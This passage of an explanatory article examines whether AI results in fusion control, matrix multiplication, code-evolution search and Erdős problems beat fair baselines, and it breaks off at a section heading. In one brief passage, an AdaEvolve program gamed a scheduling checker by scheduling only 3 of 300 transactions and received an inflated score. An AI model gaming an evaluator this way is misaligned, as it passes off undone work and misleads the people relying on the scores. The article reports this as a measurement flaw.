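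*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer comparison. In each of seven experiments, PID controlled the plasma's height for 100 milliseconds, then the AI controller took over for the next 100. Both usually kept the error between 1 and 5 mm, and the AI controller used less voltage every time. Because PID always went first, the AI controller started with a plasma that PID was already controlling. When the plasma's current began to fall later in one experiment, the AI controller became less accurate.

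The PID controller was again the one in everyday use, and Xing and colleagues say it often leaves vertical swings of about 5 cm in some plasma shapes. They also ran a simulated contest in which the plasma had to rise by 5 cm and come back down. It included LQR, a conventional controller that gets its settings from a mathematical model of the plasma. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

| Controller | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Typical voltage |
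|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.67 | 35.7 |
| LQR | 96.07 | 37.7 |
| LQR with accumulated error | 9.20 | 36.8 |
| AI | 14.14 | 24.4 |
| AI with accumulated error | 3.06 | 30.3 |

The AI controller was less accurate than PID until it was given information about accumulated error, which made it more accurate than PID. The same information improved LQR tenfold. A comparison that gave it to only one controller would therefore be a poor test of the value of reinforcement learning.

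Even the PID result depends on tuning. The controller's integral term was about a twelfth as strong in this comparison as in the settings Xing and colleagues had used to reproduce the machine's real controller. The stronger setting might have performed better or worse.

### The missing test of the 2022 result

The closest thing to a fair comparison on TCV tested a different kind of AI. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to calculate the coil currents for a desired plasma shape during the experiment, and conventional control loops to produce those currents. They compared this hybrid with other controllers on plasmas that must stay balanced between two points, one at the top and one at the bottom.

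For a symmetrical plasma, the hybrid was more accurate than both TCV's standard control and a fast conventional controller built to keep this balance. The fast controller relied on a simplified estimate of the balance, which may have hurt its score. For an asymmetrical plasma, the hybrid beat standard control but lost to isoflux control, an established method that corrects the shape through continuous feedback. Whether an AI controller wins on the same machine can therefore depend on which conventional method is used as the baseline. Each comparison used only one run per controller.

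Wang and colleagues did not rerun the 2022 controller, and no one appears to have compared it with a conventional controller on equal terms. A fair comparison would need a conventional controller that specialists had tuned for the same shapes, and the one already installed may not be good enough. For example, Wai and colleagues calculated that a more systematic conventional design could remove a vertical wobble on the American tokamak NSTX-U, where the shape and height controllers had been interfering with each other.

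*Praxist* (2026) describes two useful baselines for a simulated version of the problem. One applies the planned voltages without feedback, which shows how much of the task needs a controller. The other is based on the control system that the British tokamak MAST-U used in its 2022–2023 experiments. To test the claim about design effort, researchers would also have to give an AI team and a conventional team the same unfamiliar plasma shape and record the working hours and machine time each needed to reach the same accuracy.

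## Comparison with earlier records: multiplying matrices

Researchers would need machine time and a well-tuned rival to settle which fusion controller is better. Comparison looks easier in mathematics, because researchers publish their best results and anyone can check a new one. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a famous method from 1969. The new method is correct, but a method published in 1970 needs only 46. Whether AlphaEvolve set a record depends on what else the method must do.

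### Why the number of multiplications matters

A matrix is a table of numbers. Computers multiply matrices all the time, for instance to draw graphics and run neural networks. The school method calculates each entry of the answer by multiplying one row of the first matrix by one column of the second, number by number, and adding the results. For two 4×4 matrices, this takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries.

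In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method multiplies sums of entries and uses some of the products more than once. Suppose the top row of the first matrix is *a*, *b* and the right-hand column of the second is *f*, *h*. The top-right entry of the answer should be *af + bh*, and Strassen gets it from two products:

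*a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh*

This saves nothing by itself, but the product *(a + b)h* also helps to calculate another entry.

The method still works if *a*, *b* and the rest are themselves small matrices, called blocks. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so Strassen's method needs seven block multiplications. Each of those takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 7 × 7 = 49. A fast method for small matrices gives a fast method for large ones, as the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams explained in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024).

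Strassen's method uses more additions than the school method, but adding two large blocks is much cheaper than multiplying them. For very large matrices, the number of multiplications therefore determines how fast the total work grows. If a method multiplies 4×4 arrangements of blocks with *m* multiplications, the work for an *n* × *n* matrix grows roughly as *n* raised to this exponent:

*exponent = log₄ m*

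The school method's 64 gives an exponent of 3, and Strassen's 49 gives about 2.807.

### AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications

DeepMind's first system for this problem, AlphaTensor (2022), used reinforcement learning, as the fusion controller did. The team turned the search into a single-player game that starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers representing the matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts a pattern corresponding to one multiplication, and the player tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*, even relatively simple cases can offer more than a trillion options at each move.

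AlphaTensor found a method for 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Anything added to itself equals 0, so unwanted terms cancel if they come in pairs. With ordinary numbers they would remain. AlphaTensor found many new methods for ordinary 4×4 matrices, but none with fewer than 49 multiplications. The 47-multiplication method also needs more additions. A reader of the blog post *Matrix multiplication update* counted 340, compared with 165 for Strassen's method applied twice.

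Some of AlphaTensor's other records did not last long. It had reduced the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer published a method that needs 95, found with their own search procedure. For ordinary 5×5 matrices, human-designed search methods had reduced the number to 93 by early 2025.

### How AlphaEvolve works

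AlphaTensor was built for one problem, and DeepMind could not extend it to others. AlphaEvolve is a general code-evolution system. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is a second program that scores the results. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It selects earlier programs and their scores from a database and puts them into a prompt.
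2. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to one of the programs.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The system adds the result to the database, which keeps a varied collection of good programs.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by improving a program that searches for such methods. The team started it with a standard search that begins with random numbers and gradually adjusts them to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each new version from many random starting points, then recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the numbers to whole or half values so the final formulas would be exact.

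The best program came from 15 successive changes by the language models. These included adding random noise to help the search explore and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values. For some matrix sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program, but the 4×4 result came from a simple starting program.

Novikov and colleagues list 16 matrix sizes in their main table. AlphaEvolve beat the best known method for 14 of them and tied on the other two, 3×3 and 5×5. For 5×5, it matched the 93 multiplications that the human-designed search had reached.

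### Waksman's 46 multiplications

Soon after the announcement, John May (2025) pointed out in *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* that in 1968, a year before Strassen's paper, Shmuel Winograd had published a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970. AlphaEvolve's result was therefore not a record for simply multiplying two 4×4 matrices of numbers with as few multiplications as possible.

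Winograd's method shows what is different about these older approaches. Suppose a row begins with *a₁*, *a₂* and a column begins with *b₁*, *b₂*, so that the answer must include *a₁b₁ + a₂b₂*. Winograd multiplies two sums that each mix the matrices:

*(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) = a₁a₂ + a₁b₁ + b₂a₂ + b₂b₁*

When he subtracts *a₁a₂* and *b₂b₁*, he is left with the two products he wants from a single multiplication. The subtracted terms take multiplications too, but *a₁a₂* depends only on the row and *b₂b₁* only on the column, so he can calculate each once and use it four times. The total is 8 multiplications for the rows, 8 for the columns and 32 for the 16 entries, or 48.

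But the expansion contains *b₂a₂*, and the answer needs *a₂b₂*. For numbers these are the same, because numbers commute, meaning that their order in a multiplication makes no difference. Matrices generally don't commute. If *a₂* and *b₂* are blocks, *b₂a₂* is usually a different matrix from *a₂b₂*, and the method gives a wrong answer. Waksman's method has the same limitation. AlphaEvolve's method, like Strassen's, always keeps the entries of the first matrix on the left, so it works on blocks and can be applied again and again:

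*exponent for 49 multiplications = log₄ 49 ≈ 2.807*

*exponent for 48 multiplications = log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792*

Waksman's 46 has no exponent of this kind. It can still help with larger matrices, because someone could use Strassen's method on the blocks and switch to Waksman's at the last step, when the blocks have shrunk to 4×4 tables of numbers. That combination is a stronger baseline than Strassen's method alone, and its multiplications are easy to count:

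| Matrix size | Strassen only | Strassen, then Waksman | AlphaEvolve only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 49 | 46 | 48 |
| 16×16 | 2,401 | 2,254 | 2,304 |
| 64×64 | 117,649 | 110,446 | 110,592 |
| 256×256 | 5,764,801 | 5,411,854 | 5,308,416 |

AlphaEvolve's method needs slightly more multiplications than this baseline for matrices up to 64×64, but fewer at 256×256. With the same switch at the last step, it needs 48 × 46 = 2,208 multiplications for 16×16 matrices, fewer than any of the three methods in the table. The objection based on the 1970 result holds for single 4×4 matrices of numbers, but AlphaEvolve's method is an improvement when the entries are blocks.

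### What DeepMind wrote and what the press wrote

In their abstract, Novikov and colleagues describe the result as "the first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting". The claim refers to methods that work on blocks, and so can be applied recursively to larger matrices. They acknowledge in a footnote that other algorithms use fewer than 49 multiplications but can't be applied this way.

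The public announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), left this out. It describes Strassen's algorithm as "previously known as the best in this setting", and the only setting it mentions is the multiplication of 4×4 complex-valued matrices. Complex numbers commute like ordinary numbers, so Waksman's method works for them with 46 multiplications, and the announcement's claim is wrong as written.

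Journalists then dropped more of the conditions. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reported that the new method was in some cases faster than the fastest known method, which it credited to Strassen. Decades earlier, researchers had found methods with much lower exponents than Strassen's, and a method with fewer multiplications isn't necessarily faster on a real computer. R&D World wrote that Strassen's 49 steps "had never been beaten for general matrices". Neither article mentioned Waksman's method.

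### Davis's doubts and a version without complex numbers

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was impressed by the range of problems AlphaEvolve had handled but doubted that its matrix methods had much practical or theoretical value. He notes in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the 48-multiplication method uses complex numbers even when both matrices contain only real ones. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. Depending on how many of the 48 steps involve complex numbers, the method would need between 47 + 3 = 50 and 48 × 3 = 144 real multiplications, always more than Strassen's 49.

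Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed this problem in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They found a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's complex coefficients into ordinary fractions without altering matrix multiplication itself. Their version still needs 48 multiplications and works on blocks, in any number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0.

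Dumas and colleagues also reduced the number of additions the method needs. John May had counted 1,264 additions in AlphaEvolve's original formulas, compared with 318 for Strassen's method before any simplification. The running time the group gives for its streamlined version implies 315 additions and scalings per use. Even so, May says the school method, with well-organised use of memory, is usually the fastest in practice.

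Davis's second doubt was about the exponent. AlphaEvolve set a record for one matrix size, but its general-purpose exponent of 2.792 is far above the 2.37 that theorists had already reached. The theorists' methods save work only on impossibly large matrices, but a lower exponent also existed among methods for small ones. *Matrix multiplication update* describes a method by the mathematician A. V. Smirnov that multiplies a 3×3 matrix by a 3×6 matrix with 40 multiplications, which gives an exponent of about 2.774.

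Davis also asked for information about failed attempts, computing resources and the hours people spent. DeepMind had described only the successes among more than 50 other mathematical problems it gave to AlphaEvolve. It was more open about matrices, publishing the results that only matched earlier records as well as those that beat them. But it did not report the total computing budget, so it is hard to say whether a conventional search with the same budget would also have found a method with 48 multiplications.

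The lowest known number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices is 46, 47, 48 or 49, depending on the conditions:

| Method | Multiplications | Which numbers? | Works on blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen, applied twice (1969) | 49 | Any | Yes |
| Winograd (1968) | 48 | Any that commute | No |
| Waksman (1970) | 46 | Any that commute and allow division by 2 | No |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Modulo 2 only | Yes |
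| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Complex | Yes |
| Dumas and colleagues (2025) | 48 | Any except where 1 + 1 = 0 | Yes |

A claim to have beaten a record means little without the information in the last two columns. Waksman's result is a weak baseline for a method that must work on blocks, because it doesn't work on blocks, and Strassen's is a weak baseline for a single 4×4 matrix of numbers.

### The general exponent: from 2.371 to 9/4

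Theorists have mostly studied the more general question of how low the exponent can go if the blocks can be any size. They call this lowest value ω (omega). It can't be less than 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. Since the 1980s, almost all progress had come from a technique called the laser method, which gives an upper limit for ω that gets lower as people find better solutions to a difficult optimisation problem.

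In August 2026, AlphaEvolve helped Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues slightly lower the upper limit on the matrix multiplication exponent, from 2.371339 to 2.371177 (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, 2026). The team included Josh Alman, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Renfei Zhou, who had helped set the previous record, so the strongest competitors took part.

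The team also measured how much AlphaEvolve had added. The researchers first rewrote the optimisation problem so that they could adjust about 7 million numbers instead of 25,000, and designed a new program to solve it. This lowered the limit by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the program, which brought the total reduction to about 0.000162. People therefore produced about 60% of the gain and AlphaEvolve about 40%, although people might have achieved some of AlphaEvolve's share with more work. Without the intermediate figure, readers could easily have credited AI with the whole improvement.

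The August record lasted less than two months. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI-generated proofs lowered the limit to 2.258 in late September and to 9/4, or 2.25, in early October. The limit fell by about 0.121 from the August record, while all the improvements to the laser method between 1990 and August 2026 had lowered it by only about 0.004, from 2.3755.

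OpenAI's October proof covered calculations with complex numbers and did not give an explicit algorithm. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, soon provided explicit algorithms. Pass's algorithm works with whole numbers and, like Strassen's, is a fixed recipe for multiplying an arrangement of blocks, which the user applies repeatedly. But it is a "galactic" algorithm, meaning that its overheads are too large for it to be of practical use.

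On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. Many experts had expected it to be 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected any lower limit above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. A weak baseline can't explain these results, because specialists had worked on the upper limit for more than 50 years and the proof of the lower limit rules out any smaller exponent.

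The theorem is much less informative about small matrices. It implies that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4) ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions, which for 4×4 matrices is only 12. One open problem listed in Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* is to find a method that works on blocks of complex numbers and uses fewer than 48 multiplications. Epoch AI thinks 48 is probably not the minimum, but warns that someone might beat it just by using more computing power, without learning anything new about the mathematics.

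## Controlled experiments: elaborate AI search against simple sampling

AlphaEvolve's matrix records don't show whether a simpler use of the same language model would have found them too. Gideoni and colleagues ran controlled experiments on this kind of question, covering mathematical bounds, AI agent design, hard optimisation puzzles and machine-learning competitions.

AlphaEvolve isn't public, so most of the tests used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system from Sakana AI. It combines several language models, keeps an archive of programs and uses rules to choose which ones to improve. Users can adjust tens of settings.

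### Two simple methods

Both simple methods ask a language model for programs, score the results automatically and keep the best one.

Independent sampling gives the model the same instructions again and again. No attempt has any connection to the others.

Sequential sampling lets the model see some earlier work:

1. The model writes 20 programs from the basic instructions.
2. For each new program, a script picks three programs at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round, and adds them and their scores to the instructions.
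3. After ten rounds of 20 programs, the process starts again from nothing.

In sequential sampling, a poor program that runs is as likely to go into the next prompt as an excellent one. Gideoni and colleagues accept that this is still a basic form of code evolution, so their experiment mainly tests the archive, selection rules and mixture of models that more elaborate systems add.

### Nine problems at $20 each

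The mathematical problems came from the AlphaEvolve paper. Three concern functions, two concern sets or overlaps of numbers, and four are geometric. The kissing problem, for example, is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12, but the test used the 11-dimensional version. The Heilbronn problem is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. For every problem, a program outputs a list of numbers and a checker scores the list.

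All the methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same brief instructions. The models' training data ended in January 2025, before AlphaEvolve's results came out, so the models could not have memorised those results. The team also tuned ShinkaEvolve, which did worse on its default settings, and Robert Lange, the lead author of the ShinkaEvolve paper, helped with the runs. Careless handling is therefore unlikely to explain why ShinkaEvolve did badly. The $20 budget also exceeded the roughly $12 that its developers had spent on their own circle-packing run.

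| Problem | Better | Record listed before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
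| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio for 16 points | Lower | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn, 11 points | Higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
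| 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling won on two, tied on two and lost on five. Both simple methods were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many programs at once.

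### Hints that help only one system

ShinkaEvolve succeeded on the circle problem in one of three runs without expert hints and in all three runs with them. With so few runs, the difference could be luck. Even if the hints had no effect, four successes in six runs would be split this way between the two groups one time in five.

The team then gave the same hints to the simple methods, and both did worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to prevent the particular mistakes their system makes. Independent sampling did benefit from a different kind of help. In an earlier version of the study, the team gave it a function that calculates the largest possible radii for any set of circle centres, and it found ShinkaEvolve's best packing within 1,000 attempts.

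Giving two systems identical instructions therefore does not always make a comparison fair, because instructions written by one system's developers may handicap the other. The main experiment reduces this risk by using brief instructions.

### A better problem instead of a better search

The uncertainty inequality is about a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a combination of waves. Let *A(f)* be the distance from zero beyond which a function *f* is never negative. For a certain class of functions, *f* and its transform *f̂* cannot both have a very small *A*:

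*A(f) × A(f̂) ≥ C*

Mathematicians want the largest *C* for which this is always true. Any function in the class gives an upper limit, because *C* can't be greater than that function's product. Researchers therefore look for functions with a small product.

In AlphaEvolve's version of the problem, programs could combine only four particular polynomials, which left three numbers to choose. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid rounding errors. For the same $20, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3482:

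*gain from search = 0.3523 − 0.3521 = 0.0002*

*gain from the new formulation = 0.3521 − 0.3482 = 0.0039*

The larger gain came from a change people made, and it was about 20 times the smaller one. Such changes can also lower scores. When the team limited the radius of each circle in the packing problem to 0.1, all three methods fell to the same score, 2.514. Gideoni and colleagues note that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, also found that a good formulation or a relevant theorem could decide whether the system improved a bound or got stuck.

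The new bound of 0.3482 was not a record, however. *Positive quasimodular forms and the sign uncertainty principle* (2026) lists the best bounds as square roots. Squaring them gives 0.3523 for the old bound, 0.3283 for a later calculation by Cohn and Gonçalves, and 0.3216 for a newer AlphaEvolve result. Cohn and Gonçalves's figure predates AlphaEvolve's, so the 0.3523 in the table was already a weak baseline. All these bounds use functions from the same broad family, a polynomial multiplied by a bell-shaped curve. That fits the argument that the choice of functions matters a great deal, but the figures don't show how much of AlphaEvolve's later gain came from search.

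### False winners in agent design

The second area was the design of "scaffolds", fixed sequences of language-model calls for answering a question. A scaffold might ask for an answer, then a criticism, then a revision. ShinkaEvolve, a system called ADAS and independent sampling each generated designs, tested them on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and selected the best. The team then tested the selected designs on the 2025 questions. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, answered the questions in every case.

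All the chosen designs did worse on the 2025 questions than a plain majority vote, in which the model answers the same question five or ten times and the most common answer wins. The searches had picked designs that were lucky. AIME has only 30 questions a year, and the searches tried each question three times per design. The team estimated that reducing the standard deviation of a typical score to half a percentage point would take more than 60 tries per question. With three tries, it would be at least:

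*0.5 × √(60 ÷ 3) ≈ 2.2 percentage points*

Suppose a search tests 50 designs that are all equally good. It will choose the design with the highest score and report that score, which on average will be about 2.25 standard deviations, or 5 points, too high. The real searches showed a similar pattern. Their designs lost more than 10 points between the two sets of questions, while majority voting lost about 5, so harder questions probably explain only part of the designs' drop.

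When the team tested the designs ten times per question, ShinkaEvolve's design had a 49% chance of beating the independently sampled one in any single run. Improving how designs were scored helped more than improving the search. When the team retested the top 20% of the independently sampled designs more thoroughly before choosing, it found one about as good as a majority vote of ten. Sampling had already produced this design, but three tries per question had not been enough to identify it.

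### Optimisation puzzles and machine-learning competitions

Each method could write 50 programs for each of ten hard optimisation tasks from a benchmark called ALE-Bench. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Gideoni and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits part of a program when a complete rewrite would be better, and it can follow a poor idea for too long because it always builds on earlier programs.

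The machine-learning test used ten past competitions from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours for each. The elaborate system was AIDE, built for this kind of competition. Sequential sampling beat AIDE in six competitions, but independent sampling beat it in only two. Sequential sampling and AIDE each beat the median human entrant in eight competitions and would have won gold medals in two.

Almost none of the simple methods' programs ran at the first attempt, so the team added a step that let the model read the error messages and fix its code. This kind of feedback is clearly useful. AIDE is also simpler than some other code-evolution systems, which makes this a weaker test of whether complexity helps.

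### One run per problem

Because of the cost, the team ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem. For the simple methods, it could estimate the role of luck by generating extra programs. If *c* out of *n* independently sampled programs match ShinkaEvolve's score, the chance that a smaller batch of *k* programs includes at least one of them is:

*chance = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)*

Here *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For instance, if 4 of 2,000 programs are good enough, a batch of 500 has about a 68% chance of containing at least one. There is no similar estimate for ShinkaEvolve, and the hints experiment suggests that its results vary a lot between runs.

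Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured this kind of variation by running three other code-evolution systems 40 times each on five tasks. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve had the best average score for a single run, but EvoX led when only the best of each system's 40 runs counted. On a task about the cost of sending data between computers, EvoX ranked last with one run and first with 40.

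So the table doesn't establish that sequential sampling is better than ShinkaEvolve. Four wins, three losses and two ties are about what two equally good methods would produce. But even equal performance weakens the case for the more complicated system, as do the tests in the other three areas.

Extra runs can also expose a faulty measure. On a scheduling task in Oved and colleagues' study, one AdaEvolve program scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. It had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the official checker accepted the schedule.

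### The kissing problem and larger budgets

Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at much larger budgets. The result on the kissing problem is the strongest reason in their table to doubt this. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while the simple methods reached 438. AlphaEvolve's developers did not disclose its budget, which was probably far above $20, and the system may also have had more expert guidance, so the gap can't be attributed to evolutionary search alone. But the experiment provides no evidence that more sampling would close it.

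*New upper bounds for average kissing numbers* (2026) gives 438 as the known figure for a lattice, an arrangement in which the spheres' centres lie on a regular grid. The language model may just have reproduced this known result. Gideoni and colleagues observe that models tend to construct an answer to this problem directly rather than extend the best known arrangement.

Later progress came from doing that. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems and read and discuss each other's work. The record in 11 dimensions had stood at 582 spheres for about 40 years before a mathematician raised it to 592 in 2022 and AlphaEvolve raised it to 593. One agent on the site took another's nearly valid arrangement of 594 spheres and reduced the overlaps until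 they were tiny. It found that the numbers describing the angles between spheres were now almost whole numbers, and rounding them gave an exact arrangement. Further work showed that the arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres had 496 spheres in common, and by May 2026 agents had reached 604.

Sequential sampling is badly suited to this kind of work because it picks earlier programs at random and starts over after ten rounds. But anyone could enter an agent in EinsteinArena, so it did not control for differences in models, budgets or the amount of human help.

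Results from EinsteinArena cast doubt on one of Gideoni and colleagues' explanations, that simple and elaborate methods reach the same ceiling on a given problem. For the second autocorrelation inequality, where higher is better, the best score in the $20 experiment was 0.8955. By May 2026, agents on EinsteinArena had reached 0.9626. ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods had all stopped far short of that score, so their similar results can't show how they would compare with more time and money.

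### Newer comparisons

Google DeepMind researchers, including several of AlphaEvolve's developers, have since published a comparison at a larger budget. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tried to prove open conjectures from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their full system, which combined an evolutionary database with the specialised theorem prover AlphaProof, solved 9 of 353 problems at a few hundred dollars each.

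The team then gave those nine problems to a basic agent, a language model that wrote a proof in Lean, read the error messages and tried again. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Many copies of the agent worked independently. The basic agent also solved all nine, which surprised the team. The full system cost two to five times less on two of the problems, but about twice as much on the others the team compared.

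This design slightly favoured the full system, because the basic agent could tie with it but had no chance to solve a problem it had missed. The quality of the language model made a much clearer difference. The basic agent solved none of the nine problems with smaller models, and AlphaProof on its own also solved none. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that when they planned the project, simple agents had performed poorly on competition problems. They expect the full system's remaining advantage to shrink as language models improve.

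Evolutionary search sometimes beats simple sampling at an equal budget. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) tested programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method had ten runs of 64 attempts, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The evolutionary versions kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after its first few attempts. This is evidence against independent sampling, but the paper didn't test a method like sequential sampling, so it doesn't show whether selecting the best programs was necessary for the improvement.

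Very simple systems can set records too. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new entries on Packomania, a website that tracks circle-packing records, at a cost of $28. The system is one Python script that makes a single model call at each step and has no evolutionary database.

Many developers still don't make the comparison. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommending and ranking items. None had been compared with a random search given the same budget.

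### What the language model adds

The table's column of earlier records is a better guide to what the language model itself contributes than the comparison with ShinkaEvolve. For $20 a problem, sequential sampling beat the listed record on four of the nine problems: the uncertainty inequality, the distance ratio, the Heilbronn problem and the 26 circles. On the other five, it fell short of what people had already achieved.

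The four wins are a little weaker than they first appear. The listed record for the uncertainty inequality was out of date, and conventional software does just as well on the distance ratio. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, wrote the distance problem as equations and gave it to two general-purpose optimisation programs, Xpress and SCIP. They reached 12.88924, rounded up, which matches the $20 result and is slightly better than AlphaEvolve's. They also packed 32 circles into a square with a total radius of 2.93957, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. Some of the team work for FICO, which sells Xpress, but they checked their solutions with AlphaEvolve's published code.

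The two approaches also overlap. A follow-up paper, *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026), cites an attempt to reproduce AlphaEvolve in which the language model wrote a program that called a standard optimisation routine. Some of the credit for AI's geometric records may therefore belong to conventional optimisers. In such cases, the language model contributes by choosing a suitable method and writing the code for it, which can save an expert time, particularly on harder shapes. Berthold and colleagues needed only textbook definitions to describe circles in a square, but had to derive a new set of equations for circles in an ellipse.

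## Checks against the literature: mathematical problems listed as open

Anyone can compare two circle packings by measuring them, but a proof has no such score. When an AI system proves a conjecture listed as unsolved, the baseline is everything mathematicians have already published, and checking the claim means looking for an earlier proof. That is difficult because nobody keeps a complete record of which questions mathematicians have answered.

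### What "open" means on a list

AI developers have often tested their systems on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, launched a website in 2023 to collect these problems and track progress on them. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom hoped that modern techniques would resolve the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones. By early 2026 the site listed 1,179 problems and classed 483 of them as solved.

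Most of the others were labelled "open". Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that this means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one, which is a weaker claim than that nobody knows the answer.

A search can easily miss a solution whose author never mentioned Erdős. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have realised this. Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

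### Ten "unsolved" problems in October 2025

In October 2025, the OpenAI researcher Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open", and significant partial progress on eleven others. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then described the ten as "previously unsolved" and said they had been open for decades. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which Bloom had not known about. Weil deleted his post.

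Sellke's wording was accurate, because the problems were listed as open. Weil turned a statement about a website into a statement about mathematics.

Finding the papers was still useful. Bloom could correct the list, and mathematicians who consulted it would no longer spend time on questions already answered. For one of the eleven partly solved problems, GPT-5 found a paper that corrected an error in Erdős's original work. Searches like these can take experts a lot of time. When Feng and colleagues later checked a batch of AI-written proofs, their experts found it harder to determine whether the results were already in the literature than to check the mathematics.

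### The Gemini study of 700 problems

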